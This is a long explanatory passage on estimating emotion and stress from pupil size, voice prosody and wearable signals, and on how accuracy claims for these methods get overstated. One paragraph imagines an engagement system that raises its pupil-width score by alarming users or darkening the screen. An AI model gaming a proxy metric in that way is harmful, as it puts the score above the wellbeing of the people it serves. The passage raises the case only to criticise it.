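In the 1960s the psychologists Eckhard Hess and James Polt asked people to do sums in their heads. Harder sums, such as 16 × 23, widened the pupil more than easy ones, such as 7 × 8, and the pupil was widest just before the person answered. In a classic 1966 memory experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Jackson Beatty asked people to remember strings of digits, and the longer the string, the wider their pupils became. Mathôt tried a version on himself with strings of three, five and seven digits. Even when he averaged 25 trials for each length, the effect was tiny compared with his pupils' response to light.

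These effects occur whether people see or hear a task. In *Effects of Visual and Verbal Presentation on Cognitive Load*, Klingner, Tversky and Hanrahan gave people multiplication, digit memory and vigilance tasks both aloud and on a screen. They controlled for the known visual influences on the pupil and found similar patterns of widening either way.

But a wider pupil doesn't mean that someone is doing well at the task. In a later arithmetic experiment that Mathôt describes, the pupils of people with lower aptitude test scores widened more on hard problems, presumably because they had to try harder. Pupils also shrink when a task becomes too hard. Granholm, Asarnow and colleagues (1996) gave 22 students strings of 5, 9 and 13 digits to remember. The students' pupils widened as the load grew towards the limit of memory, levelled off, and then shrank when the string was too long to hold. A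 tutoring app therefore couldn't determine from a student's shrinking pupils whether the problem had become easy or the student could no longer follow it.

### Emotion

In the picture experiment by Bradley and colleagues, pupils began to widen more for emotional photographs, pleasant or unpleasant, about two seconds after a picture appeared, and the difference lasted until the picture disappeared. The earlier experiments that had linked pupil size to valence rather than arousal were weak, and some used only about five people and five pictures. A larger study in 1973 took 81,600 measurements from photographs of 34 people's pupils, but its results were confusing, and the researchers had not matched the pictures for arousal.

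More recent work confirms that emotional pictures widen the pupil. *The pupil's response to affective pictures* (Snowden, O'Farrell and colleagues, 2016) compared fearful and neutral images closely matched in brightness, contrast, colour and complexity. The fearful images widened the pupil more, whether they appeared for a tenth of a second or three seconds. Neither repeating the images nor asking people to name the emotion weakened the effect.

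It is less clear whether valence affects pupil size independently of arousal. In *Ability to Maintain Internal Arousal and Motivation Modulates Brain Responses to Emotions* (2014), only negative pictures widened the pupil, and positive ones had much the same effect as neutral ones. *As Far as the Eye Can See* (2017) also found the largest pupils for unpleasant material, but the paper cautions that the material was not matched for arousal, and people had rated the unpleasant items as more arousing. Software trained on such material could seem to detect unpleasantness when it was actually detecting arousal.

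In *Multi-level processing of emotions in life motion signals revealed through pupil responses* (2024), an animated figure's happy walk widened the pupil more than a neutral walk, and a sad walk widened it less. This could be an effect of valence or of arousal, since happiness is usually higher in arousal than sadness. *The Time Course of the Pupillary Response to Auditory Emotions* (2025) reports that some experiments with sounds suggest an effect of arousal, while others suggest larger or longer responses to negative sounds. Results for smells fit the arousal account better. *Reviewing Physiological Measures of Implicit Consumer Response to Food* (2026) describes two experiments in which stronger smells went with wider pupils, and one of them included both roses and rotten eggs.

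Mental effort and emotion may widen the pupil through different muscles. Bradley and colleagues cite evidence that effort mostly relaxes the sphincter. They argue that emotion activates the dilator, because pupil size in their experiment rose and fell with skin conductance. Pupil diameter alone can't distinguish between the two.

### From video to a pupil score

A typical eye tracker shines invisible infrared light at the eye and films the reflection. Software finds the dark pupil in each frame and fits an ellipse to its edge. Bradley and colleagues recorded 60 measurements a second.

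The next step is to remove blinks. Software discards the measurements taken while the eyelid covered the pupil. It should also discard a few from just before and after the blink, when the lid hides part of the pupil and makes it look smaller. It then usually fills the gap with a straight line between the good measurements on either side.

Researchers then subtract a baseline, because people's pupils differ in size. Bradley and colleagues used the average pupil size in the second before each picture. If a pupil averages 4.0 millimetres in that second and 4.2 afterwards, the response is 0.2 millimetres. This works when the experimenter decides when each event starts and shows a plain grey screen beforehand. A conversation has no blank second, and a baseline from ten minutes earlier may reflect different light or a less tired user.

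Gaze angle is another source of error. A round pupil looks like an ellipse from the side, so its apparent area shrinks when someone looks away from the camera. *Workload assessment for mental arithmetic tasks using the task-evoked pupillary response* reports that one team found measured pupil size depended systematically on where people looked, while another argued that fitting an ellipse avoids the problem. In principle it can, because the ellipse's longer axis stays about the same length.

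The hardest step is correcting for screen brightness. In *Quantifying Emotional Arousal through Pupillary Response*, Pansara, Navyte and colleagues (2025) first showed each participant plain screens of different colours and brightness for less than two minutes, and fitted a curve to that person's pupil response to light. Participants then watched 32 emotional video clips and rated their feelings after each one. For every frame, the software predicted pupil size from brightness alone, using either the whole frame or the area around the person's gaze, whichever was brighter. The researchers subtracted this prediction from the measured pupil size and treated the remainder as arousal.

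In the 47 people whose data the researchers kept, uncorrected pupil size had an average correlation of 0.26 with self-reported arousal, and the correction raised it to 0.65. Two simpler corrections from earlier research left it at 0.26, so a rough adjustment for brightness may help very little.

The correlation of 0.65 depends on several favourable choices. The researchers averaged pupil size only over the part of each clip that ten participants had picked out as emotional. They also had to convert ratings of 12 emotions into a single arousal score, and the correlation fell to 0.33 when they used a different statistical method to do this. A more complex machine learning model reached 0.77, but everyone watched the same 32 clips and the model's inputs included the predicted response to each clip's brightness, so it could partly have learned to recognise the clips. The same model predicted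 valence less well, with a correlation of 0.60, barely higher than the 0.57 it reached without correcting for light.

Pupils also respond to brightness that people only read about or imagine. Mathôt and his colleagues found that pupils narrow slightly when people read the word "sun" compared with the word "night". In *Pupil Size Reflects Trial‐Level Variability in Imagery Vividness During Immersive Storytelling* (2026), people who listened to an audio story had smaller pupils when they imagined a bright scene than when they imagined a dark one. If larger pupils are taken as a sign of engagement, a voice assistant telling a story set at midnight might therefore seem more engaging than one telling a story set on a sunny beach, even after correcting for the brightness of the screen.

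### An illustrative example: a darker page

Suppose a woman is reading in a dark room and follows a link from a white page to a dark one. The curve that Pansara and colleagues fitted to ten people watching grey screens in a dark laboratory gives a rough idea of what her pupils would do. If L is the light reaching her eyes from the screen, in lux, then:

pupil diameter in mm ≈ 2.45 × e^(−0.564 × L) − 0.018 × L + 3.41

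The formula predicts a pupil of about 3.05 millimetres if the white page gives 20 lux, and about 4.17 millimetres if the dark page gives 2 lux. The change of page alone widens her pupils by about 1.1 millimetres.

Suppose she also finds the second page more interesting. In the video experiment, the corrected pupil was about 0.35 millimetres wider for each step of self-reported arousal, on a scale from −2 to 2. If her arousal rises by one step, her pupils widen by about 1.5 millimetres, and about three quarters of that comes from the page's colour. If the page bores her and her arousal falls by one step, her pupils still widen by about 0.8 millimetres. Without a correction for light, the app would record the boring page as a success.

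In a well-lit room the page would make less difference, because lamps and windows also light the eye. Even a good correction leaves some error. When Pansara and colleagues tested theirs on neutral images in an ordinarily lit laboratory, its predictions were off by 7.7% on average. For a 4-millimetre pupil that is about 0.3 millimetres, nearly as large as the effect of one step of arousal. The addition in this example is also approximate, because emotional arousal affects the pupil most in very dim light. The same interest could therefore produce a larger response on the dark page.

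### Laboratory trackers, headsets and webcams

Laboratory pupil tracking benefits from controlled conditions as well as good cameras. Experimenters can fix the lighting, the distance to the screen and the moment each picture appears. Bradley and colleagues also used a magnetic sensor on a headband to correct for head movements.

A virtual reality headset can hold infrared cameras close to each eye. It also blocks most of the light from the room, so its software controls nearly all the light the wearer sees. This makes it easier to correct pupil measurements for light, though the software still has to do so as scenes change from bright to dark. But the headset can slip, which changes the cameras' view of the eyes.

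Webcams have to measure pupils from much further away. *A Review on Human Comfort Factors, Measurements, and Improvements in Human–Robot Collaboration* (2022) describes a single video camera as enough for measuring pupils, and gives sampling rates of 50 and 300 measurements a second for two dedicated trackers. Resolution is probably a greater problem for a webcam than speed, since pupils take a large fraction of a second to respond. If a webcam's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 80 centimetres at the distance of the user's face, a 4-millimetre pupil is about 10 pixels across. Widening by 0.2 millimetres adds only about half a pixel.

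Small movements of the head can easily hide such a change. If the user leans in from 60 centimetres to 54, the pupil looks 11% wider on the video, as it would if it had really widened by 0.4 millimetres. People often lean towards things that interest them, so this error could be mistaken for a successful measurement. Software can reduce it by dividing the width of the pupil by the width of the iris, which stays constant. But the software then also has to find the edge of the iris, often under a half-closed eyelid.

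### Age, medication and eye colour

Pupils generally become smaller with age, and Mathôt notes that they also react to light more slowly. A standard formula for predicting pupil size from light therefore includes the viewer's age. An app that compared a 25-year-old's pupils with a 70-year-old's could mistake the effect of age for a difference in interest.

Opioids narrow the pupil. Stimulants and some antidepressants can widen it, and so can the drops that opticians use in eye examinations. Comparing each person only with their own earlier readings removes constant differences between people, but not the effect of a drug that wears off during the day. A drug that holds the pupil very wide or very narrow also leaves it less room to respond to anything else.

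Eye colour matters most for ordinary webcams. In visible light, a dark brown iris is nearly as dark as the pupil, so software struggles to find the border between them. Infrared light makes brown irises look paler, which is one reason dedicated trackers use it. Most people have brown eyes, so a webcam product tested mainly on blue-eyed people could fail for most potential users.

### What a wide pupil can mean

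Even when dim light isn't the cause, a wide pupil during an activity could mean that the person is absorbed, struggling, frightened or even losing interest. According to the adaptive-gain theory, which Mathôt describes, pupils are of intermediate size when people concentrate on one rewarding task, and larger when people are distractible and looking for something better to do. In one experiment, people repeatedly chose between four decks of cards whose payoffs slowly changed. Their pupils were larger when they tried new decks than when they stuck with a profitable one. Mathôt considers the evidence preliminary, because people also switched decks when their winnings were disappointing, and the disappointment may have affected their pupils.

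A narrow pupil is just as ambiguous, since it can go with calm or with tiredness, which also makes pupil size less steady. *Pre-stimulus pupil-linked arousal enhances initial stimulus availability and accelerates decay* (2026) describes the usual relation between arousal and performance as an inverted U, with people performing best at intermediate levels of arousal, so a wider pupil doesn't always go with better performance.

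None of these states amounts to thriving. A man who enjoys learning the piano may have wide pupils while he works through a hard passage, and so may a man who stays up until three in the morning reading insults about himself. An evening with an old friend may do either of them more good than anything on a screen, yet their pupils may stay small because they are relaxed and the kitchen light is on. A system that tried to keep their pupils wide would have no reason to suggest that evening, and could raise its score more easily by alarming them or darkening the screen.

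## Tone of voice

A voice conveys how someone feels through both the words and the prosody, which is the way the person says them. Prosody changes with arousal, much as heart rate and pupil size do, but people can control it far more easily than either. Most people can sound pleased when they aren't.

### How strain and mood change the voice

People speak by pushing air from the lungs through the larynx, where it makes the vocal folds vibrate. The rate of vibration, which listeners hear as pitch, is typically around 120 hertz for men and 200 for women. The throat, tongue, jaw and lips then shape the sound into vowels and consonants.

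Someone under strain tends to breathe faster and push the air out harder, which makes speech louder. The muscles of the larynx tighten and stretch the vocal folds, which raises the pitch. Speech often speeds up too. Low mood and tiredness tend to make speech quieter, slower, and lower and flatter in pitch, with longer pauses. The tongue and lips also tend to move less, which blurs consonants. These are only tendencies, and some people go very quiet when furious.

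Voice quality depends on how the vocal folds close. The voice sounds harsh when they press together tightly and breathy when they leave a gap. Researchers measure irregular vibration with jitter, the average change in duration from one vibration to the next, and shimmer, the equivalent for loudness. At 200 hertz, each vibration lasts about 5 milliseconds. If four vibrations in a row last 5.00, 5.05, 4.98 and 5.03 milliseconds, the changes average about 0.057 milliseconds, a jitter of 1.1%. Like RMSSD for heartbeats, jitter depends on very small differences in timing, so background noise can easily distort it.

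### From a recording to a score

Older software calculates features from a list that researchers defined by hand, such as average pitch, pitch range, loudness, pace, jitter and shimmer. A statistical model then learns how much weight to give each one. A developer can check whether a high arousal score came from a high pitch or a fast pace, but the software ignores anything that isn't on the list.

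Most recent systems start with a model pretrained on raw speech. One such model, wav2vec 2.0, learns from unlabelled recordings by predicting hidden stretches of sound. Developers then train it further on a smaller set of clips with emotion labels. *Usefulness of Emotional Prosody in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) describes a version by Wagner and colleagues that averages the model's output over the clip and converts it into scores for arousal, valence and dominance (how much in control the speaker sounds). Because this version takes in the raw waveform and not explicit pitch measurements, its scores are harder to explain.

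A newer system shows how one recording becomes a score. Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Audio System One Model*, start with Whisper, a pretrained speech recogniser. Suppose a woman says "No, it's fine, I'll do it again" into her headset. Whisper converts the recording into numbers at successive stages of processing, and the software combines the numbers from four of these stages into a single list. A language model turns a written description of each possible answer, such as "angry", into another list. A small trained network then calculates how similar the recording is to each description, on a scale from −1 to 1. It multiplies the similarity by 8 and adds an adjustment for how often listeners chose that answer in training. This gives each answer a score s, which the software converts into a probability:

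probability of an answer = e^s / (sum of e^s over all the answers)

If the similarities are 0.5 for angry, 0.4 for neutral and 0.2 for sad, the scores without the adjustment are 4, 3.2 and 1.6, and the probabilities are 65%, 29% and 6%.

Bellver-Soler and colleagues trained the system to predict what share of listeners would choose each emotion. An app could show this result as "65% angry", but the number means that about two thirds of listeners would probably call her angry, given those three choices, though she may just be tired.

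### Whose emotion the labels record

The main collection of natural emotional speech is MSP-Podcast, which researchers at the University of Texas at Dallas built from English podcasts. Each clip has one speaker and lasts 3 to 11 seconds (*Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers*, 2025). At least five paid workers listen to each clip, choose an emotion, and rate arousal, valence and dominance from 1 to 7, but the speakers are not asked what they felt. The majority choice becomes the clip's emotion and the average ratings become its scores (*Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration*, 2026).

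*VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 35 collections of emotional speech. All seven natural ones rely on listeners' judgements. For 24 of the 28 acted ones, the catalogue lists only the emotion the actor meant to express. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) points out that such a label records what the researchers requested, which may differ from what a listener heard and from what the actor felt. In an Italian acted collection where five people had also judged every clip, it found that software could recover the requested emotion more easily than the listeners' most common answer. A company could therefore quote two different accuracy figures for the same recordings, depending on which label it counted as correct.

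Software described as "detecting emotion" from speech has usually learned to predict what emotion strangers hear in a voice. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested how well strangers' impressions match what speakers report feeling, using 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes each. The speakers had rated their own feelings straight after each monologue, and outside listeners had rated the monologues in short segments.

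The researchers measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none:

CCC = 2 × covariance / [variance of A + variance of B + (mean of A − mean of B)²]

Here A and B are the two sets of ratings. Unlike ordinary correlation, CCC falls when one set is consistently too high. If both sets have a standard deviation of 1 and one is always exactly a point higher than the other, the ordinary correlation is 1 but the CCC is 0.67.

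The CCC between listeners' and speakers' ratings was 0.30 for valence and −0.04 for arousal. A sound-based model trained on podcast listeners' ratings did reasonably well at predicting how aroused the monologue listeners thought the speakers were (0.48), but failed to predict how aroused the speakers said they were (0.03). Some of the mismatch may come from comparing speakers' single ratings of whole monologues with listeners' ratings of 12-second segments, but averaging the listeners' ratings over each monologue did not improve agreement on arousal. This is discouraging for wellbeing measurement, because arousal is what sound seems to convey best.

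### Why acted speech inflates accuracy

An actor who has three seconds to sound angry will make the anger as obvious as possible, and the clip is usually recorded in a quiet room. Anger in ordinary conversation is often mild and mixed with other emotions. Software that can tell an actor's angry clips from sad ones may therefore have little success with someone who is slightly annoyed by a printer.

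Bellver-Soler and colleagues compared systems using macro-F1. The F1 score for an emotion such as anger combines the share of clips labelled "angry" by the software that really carry that label with the share of all angry clips that the software finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores over all the emotions, giving rare ones the same weight as common ones. An existing classifier, emotion2vec+, averaged 0.667 on 21 collections, many of them acted, but only 0.235 on podcasts. Acting accounts for only part of the difference, since the classifier's developers had already trained it on 17 of the 21 collections. Testing a classifier on collections used to train it is a common reason that published accuracy looks better than it will be in use.

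Acting can also hide the gap between what listeners hear and what speakers report. El-Tawil and colleagues found that in IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, listeners' ratings agreed fairly well with the actors' own (CCC of 0.56 for arousal and 0.78 for valence). But the actors had rated themselves after watching the recordings, so they were partly judging their performances as an audience would.

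### Accuracy on natural speech

*The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading recent competition, which attracted 93 research teams. Teams trained their systems on MSP-Podcast and submitted predictions for clips whose labels they could not see. The test contained 400 clips for each of eight categories: anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, contempt, disgust and neutral.

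The system in *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) won the competition's category task. It combined 14 models, nearly all of which used an automatic transcript as well as the sound, and chose the right category for 43% of clips, where random guessing would get 12.5%. The system in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) won the task of predicting arousal, valence and dominance. The organisers' baseline for the category task comes from *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026).

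| System | Arousal (CCC) | Valence (CCC) | Dominance (CCC) | Eight categories (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge baselines, 2025 | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.478 | 0.329 |
| Challenge winners, 2025 | 0.683 | 0.642 | 0.498 | 0.432 |
| Bellver-Soler and colleagues, 2026, without a transcript | 0.674 | 0.735 | 0.584 | 0.383 |

The result in the last row comes from different podcast clips, which the researchers also used while choosing their design, so it does not show that valence prediction has improved since the challenge. An earlier version of their system that also received a transcript reached a macro-F1 of 0.402, which is too close to 0.383 to be sure the difference is real.

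These results are well above chance, and some errors reflect real ambiguity, since no single answer is clearly right when five listeners split three to two. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues trained their models on the full split of votes. When they used only the winning label, the macro-F1 of their individual models fell by about 8%.

In some ways the test was also easier than everyday use. The organisers left out clips on which listeners could not agree. In the training data, 22% of clips had either no agreed emotion or one outside the eight categories, and an app in daily use would have to deal with such clips too. Natural speech is also far less evenly balanced across emotions than the test. About 35% of the training clips were neutral and only 1.3% were fearful, so software that seemed to recognise fear quite well in the challenge could still produce mostly false alarms in daily use.

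General-purpose audio language models, which take sound and answer questions in text, do worse unless developers train them for this task. The best of the six that Bellver-Soler and colleagues tested reached a macro-F1 of 0.311. Always giving each emotion its average frequency as its probability would have come closer to the listeners' votes than the stated probabilities of any of the six models. Results also depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. Zhang and colleagues gave two models five versions of the instructions, and for one model the gap between the best and worst versions exceeded 20 points of macro-F1 on 11 of the 35 collections.

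### Valence and the words

Valence, or how pleasant a feeling is, is hard to judge from tone of voice because delighted and furious shouts use the breath and vocal folds in similar ways. The words, such as "we won" or "get out", usually make the difference clear.

On the unscripted monologues, El-Tawil and colleagues compared a model that used sound with models that used only a transcript. The sound-based model predicted listeners' ratings of arousal much better, with a CCC of 0.48 against 0.11, but the transcript models predicted valence better, at up to 0.64 against 0.42. When Lertpetchpun and colleagues added transcripts to sound on podcasts, the score for valence rose from 0.700 to 0.733, but the score for arousal rose only from 0.653 to 0.669.

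A model that receives only sound can still pick up the words, so its predictions don't necessarily come from tone of voice. This may be why the gain on podcasts looks small. Whisper is a transcription model, which probably helps explain why the system by Bellver-Soler and colleagues predicted valence so well without a transcript.

To isolate tone, researchers can keep the words neutral. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested five audio language models on recordings of actors saying sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" with different emotions. The models identified the emotion correctly between 17% and 35% of the time, where uniform guessing would give 12.5%. On sarcastic and ironic speech, they scored between 36% and 39%, no better than always giving the most common answer. On laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, they did worse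 than that strategy. These were 2025 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later ones may do better. Bellver-Soler and colleagues found a similar dependence on words in the best of their six models, which kept 84% of its podcast score when given only the transcript.

Words can sometimes reveal a good deal about how speakers say they feel. El-Tawil and colleagues used a language model to rate how personally significant each monologue was to its speaker. Agreement between the same model's estimates of valence from the transcript and the speakers' own ratings reached a CCC of 0.8 for the most significant monologues, but was close to zero for the least significant. The researchers checked only a tenth of the significance ratings by hand, so the result needs repeating. It suggests that when someone tells a chatbot about her mother's illness, her words already give the system better evidence of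 her mood than her pitch could.

### The case for many distinct emotions

Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner (see the first section for their links to the Hume Initiative) argue that valence and arousal leave out much of what people hear in a voice. In *The primacy of categories in the recognition of 12 emotions in speech prosody across two cultures* (2019), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues collected 2,519 speech samples from 100 actors from five cultures. Listeners in the United States and India both recognised at least 12 kinds of emotion in the samples. Specific emotions also explained the listeners' judgements better than broad dimensions such as valence did. In *Mapping 24 emotions conveyed by brief human vocalization* (2019), the researchers found at least 24 kinds of emotion in 2,032 short sounds such as laughs, gasps and sighs.

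If these findings are right, software that reduces a voice to valence and arousal discards useful information. A sigh of relief and a sigh of boredom may both be low in arousal, but they mean different things for someone's wellbeing. The findings also give some support to the Hume Initiative's decision to rank vocal expression above pupil size and sweating, which are far less varied.

The evidence is stronger for laughs and gasps than for speech. *Superior Communication of Positive Emotions Through Nonverbal Vocalisations Compared to Speech Prosody* found that people recognised 14 positive emotions better from nonverbal sounds than from speech. They could identify awe, interest and tenderness above chance only from nonverbal sounds, and feeling respected only from speech. Someone dictating a shopping list to a voice assistant will rarely laugh or gasp.

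The two experiments by Cowen and Keltner also measured what listeners recognise, and the speech samples came from actors. The experiments show that a voice can communicate many emotions when someone tries to express them, but not that it reveals feelings the speaker isn't trying to express. The low scores on podcasts suggest that even agreement with listeners is much harder to achieve for podcast speech.

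### Language, illness and microphones

People recognise emotions above chance even in languages they don't know, according to *Processing emotional prosody in a foreign language*. But they tend to do better in their own, a pattern that *The development of cross-cultural recognition of vocal emotion during childhood and adolescence* calls the in-group advantage. In *Emotion Inferences from Vocal Expression Correlate Across Languages and Cultures* (2001), Scherer, Banse and Wallbott played meaningless sentences spoken by German actors to listeners in nine countries. German listeners identified the emotion 74% of the time, and Indonesian listeners 52%.

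Software has similar problems with unfamiliar speech. When Zhang and colleagues told one audio language model to transcribe each clip before naming the emotion, it improved on six of the seven natural collections. The exception was the only Urdu collection, and the largest gains were in English and Mandarin, which dominated the model's training data. Bellver-Soler and colleagues found that training on more varied speech helps. Adding two smaller acted collections, one English and one Italian, to the podcast training data raised their system's average macro-F1 on unfamiliar collections from 0.362 to 0.440.

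A person speaking a second language may pause to find a word, and the software may treat the pauses as a sign of low mood. If the speech recogniser also gets words wrong because of their accent, the system loses information it needs to judge valence.

Illness changes the voice. A cold swells the vocal folds and makes the voice hoarse, and Parkinson's disease often makes it quiet and flat. Software could mistake either for sadness. People also hide their feelings out of politeness. They soften their voices for strangers and managers, and some workers have to sound cheerful all day.

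Recording equipment adds its own errors. Moving away from a microphone makes a voice quieter, many laptops adjust the volume automatically, and noise suppression may remove the breaths and sighs that convey emotion. Small processing choices also matter. Bellver-Soler and colleagues found that their system's macro-F1 on unfamiliar collections fell by 0.047 when they stopped adding silence to the end of short clips. As with pupil size, comparing each person only with their own earlier recordings removes lasting differences such as accent, but not the effect of a cold or a new headset.

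### Voice screening for depression

Screening for depression differs from naming the emotion in a clip because depression lasts for weeks or longer, and a person who has it may sound cheerful at any given moment. Supporters of voice screening hope that depression leaves lasting traces in the voice. *Exploring Acoustic Correlates of Depression and Preliminary Screening Models* cites studies that found more jitter and shimmer in people with depression, along with disrupted prosody.

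Any single vocal feature may reveal very little. A meta-analysis, *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment*, found that average pitch was 1.82 hertz lower in people with depression, a difference that was not statistically significant. For a man who speaks at 120 hertz, that is about a quarter of a semitone. The paper still calls pitch "a promising avenue for early detection", which is hard to justify from that result.

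Software that combines many features does better. The best-known product came from a company called Kintsugi. Its presentation on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, describes analysing 20 seconds of speech. In a 2025 study in the *Annals of Family Medicine*, Mazur, Costantino and colleagues tested the tool on recordings from 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada. They compared its results with scores on the PHQ-9, a nine-question form about symptoms over the past two weeks, and counted a score of 10 or more as moderate to severe depression.

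The tool had a sensitivity of about 71% and a specificity of about 74%. Failory's *4 years in limbo* gives the same figures. At those rates, the tool would miss about 29 of every 100 people whose questionnaire indicated depression and wrongly flag about 26 of every 100 whose questionnaire did not. The share of its alarms that are correct therefore depends on how common depression is among the people it screens.

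Kintsugi presented voice as the objective measure that mental health care lacks. But the test measured how well the tool's results matched people's answers on a questionnaire, so it cannot show that voice is more accurate than self-report. The practical argument for the product is stronger. According to Kintsugi, doctors screen for depression at only 4% of primary care visits in the United States, so a voice check may be useful even if it is less accurate than a questionnaire, because it could reach patients who would otherwise not be screened.

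Research is also moving beyond small pilot studies. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a model from the company Ellipsis Health in a large American health organisation. The model uses both words and sound, so its success would not show that tone alone is enough to detect how severe someone's depression is.

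Some of the companies have not lasted. Clarigent Health's app transcribed and analysed counselling sessions to judge students' risk of suicide in more than 80 Cincinnati schools. The company appeared to close in early 2025, two months after a newspaper investigation, according to the Cincinnati Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website*. AI Directory reported that Kintsugi announced on 11 February 2026 that it was ending its commercial business because it could not get FDA clearance in time, and that it released its models to the public. By then it had spent four years in discussions with the agency and $16 million on regulatory work. Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) adds that the company never filed its application, so the FDA never ruled on whether the tool was accurate enough.

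## Combining signals into a stress or emotion score

Heart rate, sweating, pupil size and tone of voice all change for reasons that have little to do with how someone feels, so developers often combine several signals and use software to look for a pattern. In Northwestern University's *wearable polygraph detects hidden stress* (2026), John Rogers argues that even three or four measurements can't determine stress reliably. His team's device therefore records heart and lung sounds, skin temperature, heat flow and sweating. UC Irvine (2026) announced a wrist device that tracks both molecular and physiological markers of stress.

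Adding signals helps most when their errors have different causes. Suppose the error in each signal has a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, averaging four signals cuts the variance to 0.25. But climbing stairs raises both heart rate and sweating, so the errors in a stress score based on them can be correlated. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.5, averaging four signals only cuts the variance to about 0.63, and averaging a hundred leaves it at about 0.5. A motion sensor may therefore be more useful than another measure of arousal, because it can show that the wearer is climbing stairs.

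### From a recording to a score

Software first cuts a wristband recording into time windows, often about a minute long. At 70 beats per minute, a one-minute window contains enough heartbeats for a rough estimate of heart rate variability, but a reaction lasting ten seconds may disappear in the average. A ten-second window would catch the reaction but contain only about 12 beats.

For each window, the software calculates features, which are numbers that summarise the signals. For the heart, these might be the average rate and RMSSD. For sweating, the software first separates the slow drift in skin conductance from the fast peaks, a step that *Hybrid Feature Learning for Wearable Stress Detection* treats as necessary for accurate results. It can then count the peaks and measure their height. *Human Stress Assessment* (2022) also lists how long each peak takes to rise and to fall halfway back.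 With movement and temperature added, one minute of the man's data becomes a row of perhaps 30 numbers.

Researchers then give each row a label, such as "stress" or "rest". In a laboratory, the label usually comes from the timetable, so every window from the stressful task counts as stress. In daily life there is no timetable, so researchers have to ask people how they feel.

A classifier learns from the labelled rows. One common type, the support vector machine, finds the boundary that separates the two groups by the widest margin. Another, the random forest, builds hundreds of decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether the heart rate is above 85, and then chooses the label that most trees predict. The researchers then test the classifier on rows not used in training and usually report its accuracy, the share of windows that it labels correctly.

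An app may also turn the result into a score. If 70% of the trees classify the window as stress, the app might show "stress: 70". This number describes how much the window resembles the stress windows in the training data. It does not mean that the man is twice as stressed as someone who scores 35, and he may not feel stressed at all.

### WESAD and the meaning of "stress"

Much of this research relies on one dataset, WESAD (Wearable Stress and Affect Detection), which Philip Schmidt and colleagues released in 2018. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools for Stress* (Sathyanarayana, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of stress detection in students and people of similar age. Of these, 84 reused existing data, and 67 of those 84 used WESAD. Half of the reviewed studies therefore used data from the same 15 people, 12 men and 3 women with an average age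 of 27.5.

Each participant wore a device on the chest and another on the wrist. They spent about 20 minutes reading magazines as a baseline and watched about six and a half minutes of funny video clips. For the stress condition, they spent about ten minutes on the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard laboratory procedure. They gave a speech about themselves to a panel, then counted backwards from 2,023 in steps of 17, starting again after each mistake.

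All the windows from the speech and the counting are labelled "stress", whether the participant enjoys public speaking or dreads it. Someone who spends the baseline worrying about an unpaid bill is labelled unstressed. A classifier trained on these labels learns to recognise whether a person is taking the stress test, much as speech software trained on actors learns to recognise the emotion the actors were asked to portray.

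Labelling stress by the experiment's timetable is still defensible for some purposes. Most people find the Trier test unpleasant, and the timetable avoids relying on self-reports from people who may not notice their stress or may not admit to it. A researcher can learn from WESAD whether a new sensor responds to a strong social threat. But an app meant to show how stressful a user's week was needs labels that vary with how stressed each person felt.

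### How laboratory tests overstate accuracy

Testing a classifier on people whose data it was trained on can greatly inflate its accuracy. Suppose software starts a new one-minute window every five seconds, so that neighbouring windows share 55 seconds of data. If researchers randomly divide the windows into training and test sets, nearly every test window will have a close copy in the training set. The classifier can then do well by learning that a resting heart rate of 58 and unusually dry skin match one participant's baseline, which does not help it classify data from a new user.

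Leave-one-subject-out testing avoids this. With 15 people, the researchers train on 14, test on the fifteenth, and repeat until each person has been the test person once. Information can still leak in when the data is prepared. Because people's bodies differ, many researchers rescale each person's signals using the highest and lowest values from the whole session. A live app can't do this on the first day, since it has no record yet of how high the user's heart rate goes under stress.

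Leave-one-subject-out testing can't show that a classifier detects stress if everyone faced the same stressor. People sit quietly during the baseline but speak during the Trier test, and speaking changes their breathing, which changes their heart rate variability. A classifier could therefore score well by detecting speech, and then mistake a phone call with a friend for stress. To rule this out, researchers could add a condition in which people read a dull text aloud. They could also train the classifier on one stressor and test it on another, such as a difficult exam.

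Accuracy also depends on what stress is compared with. It is much easier to distinguish stress from sitting with a magazine than from running for a bus or watching a penalty shoot-out. WESAD includes amusement, which is pleasant but usually fairly calm, and no exercise or intense excitement. Even amusement made the task harder. Using leave-one-subject-out testing, Schmidt and colleagues reached an accuracy of up to 93% when the classifier only had to separate stress from everything else, but at most 80% when it also had to distinguish baseline from amusement. Some drop is inevitable with three categories instead of two. The 93% is also less impressive than it looks, because software that always answered "not stressed" would have been right about 70% of the time, the share of the data made up by baseline and amusement.

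When dozens of teams try many methods on the same 15 people in WESAD and publish the best results, some methods will also look good by luck. Only three of the 15 are women, so a method could fail on many women without much effect on the average. Sathyanarayana and colleagues found that only 4 of their 134 studies justified their sample size, and 37 did not report how many men and women took part.

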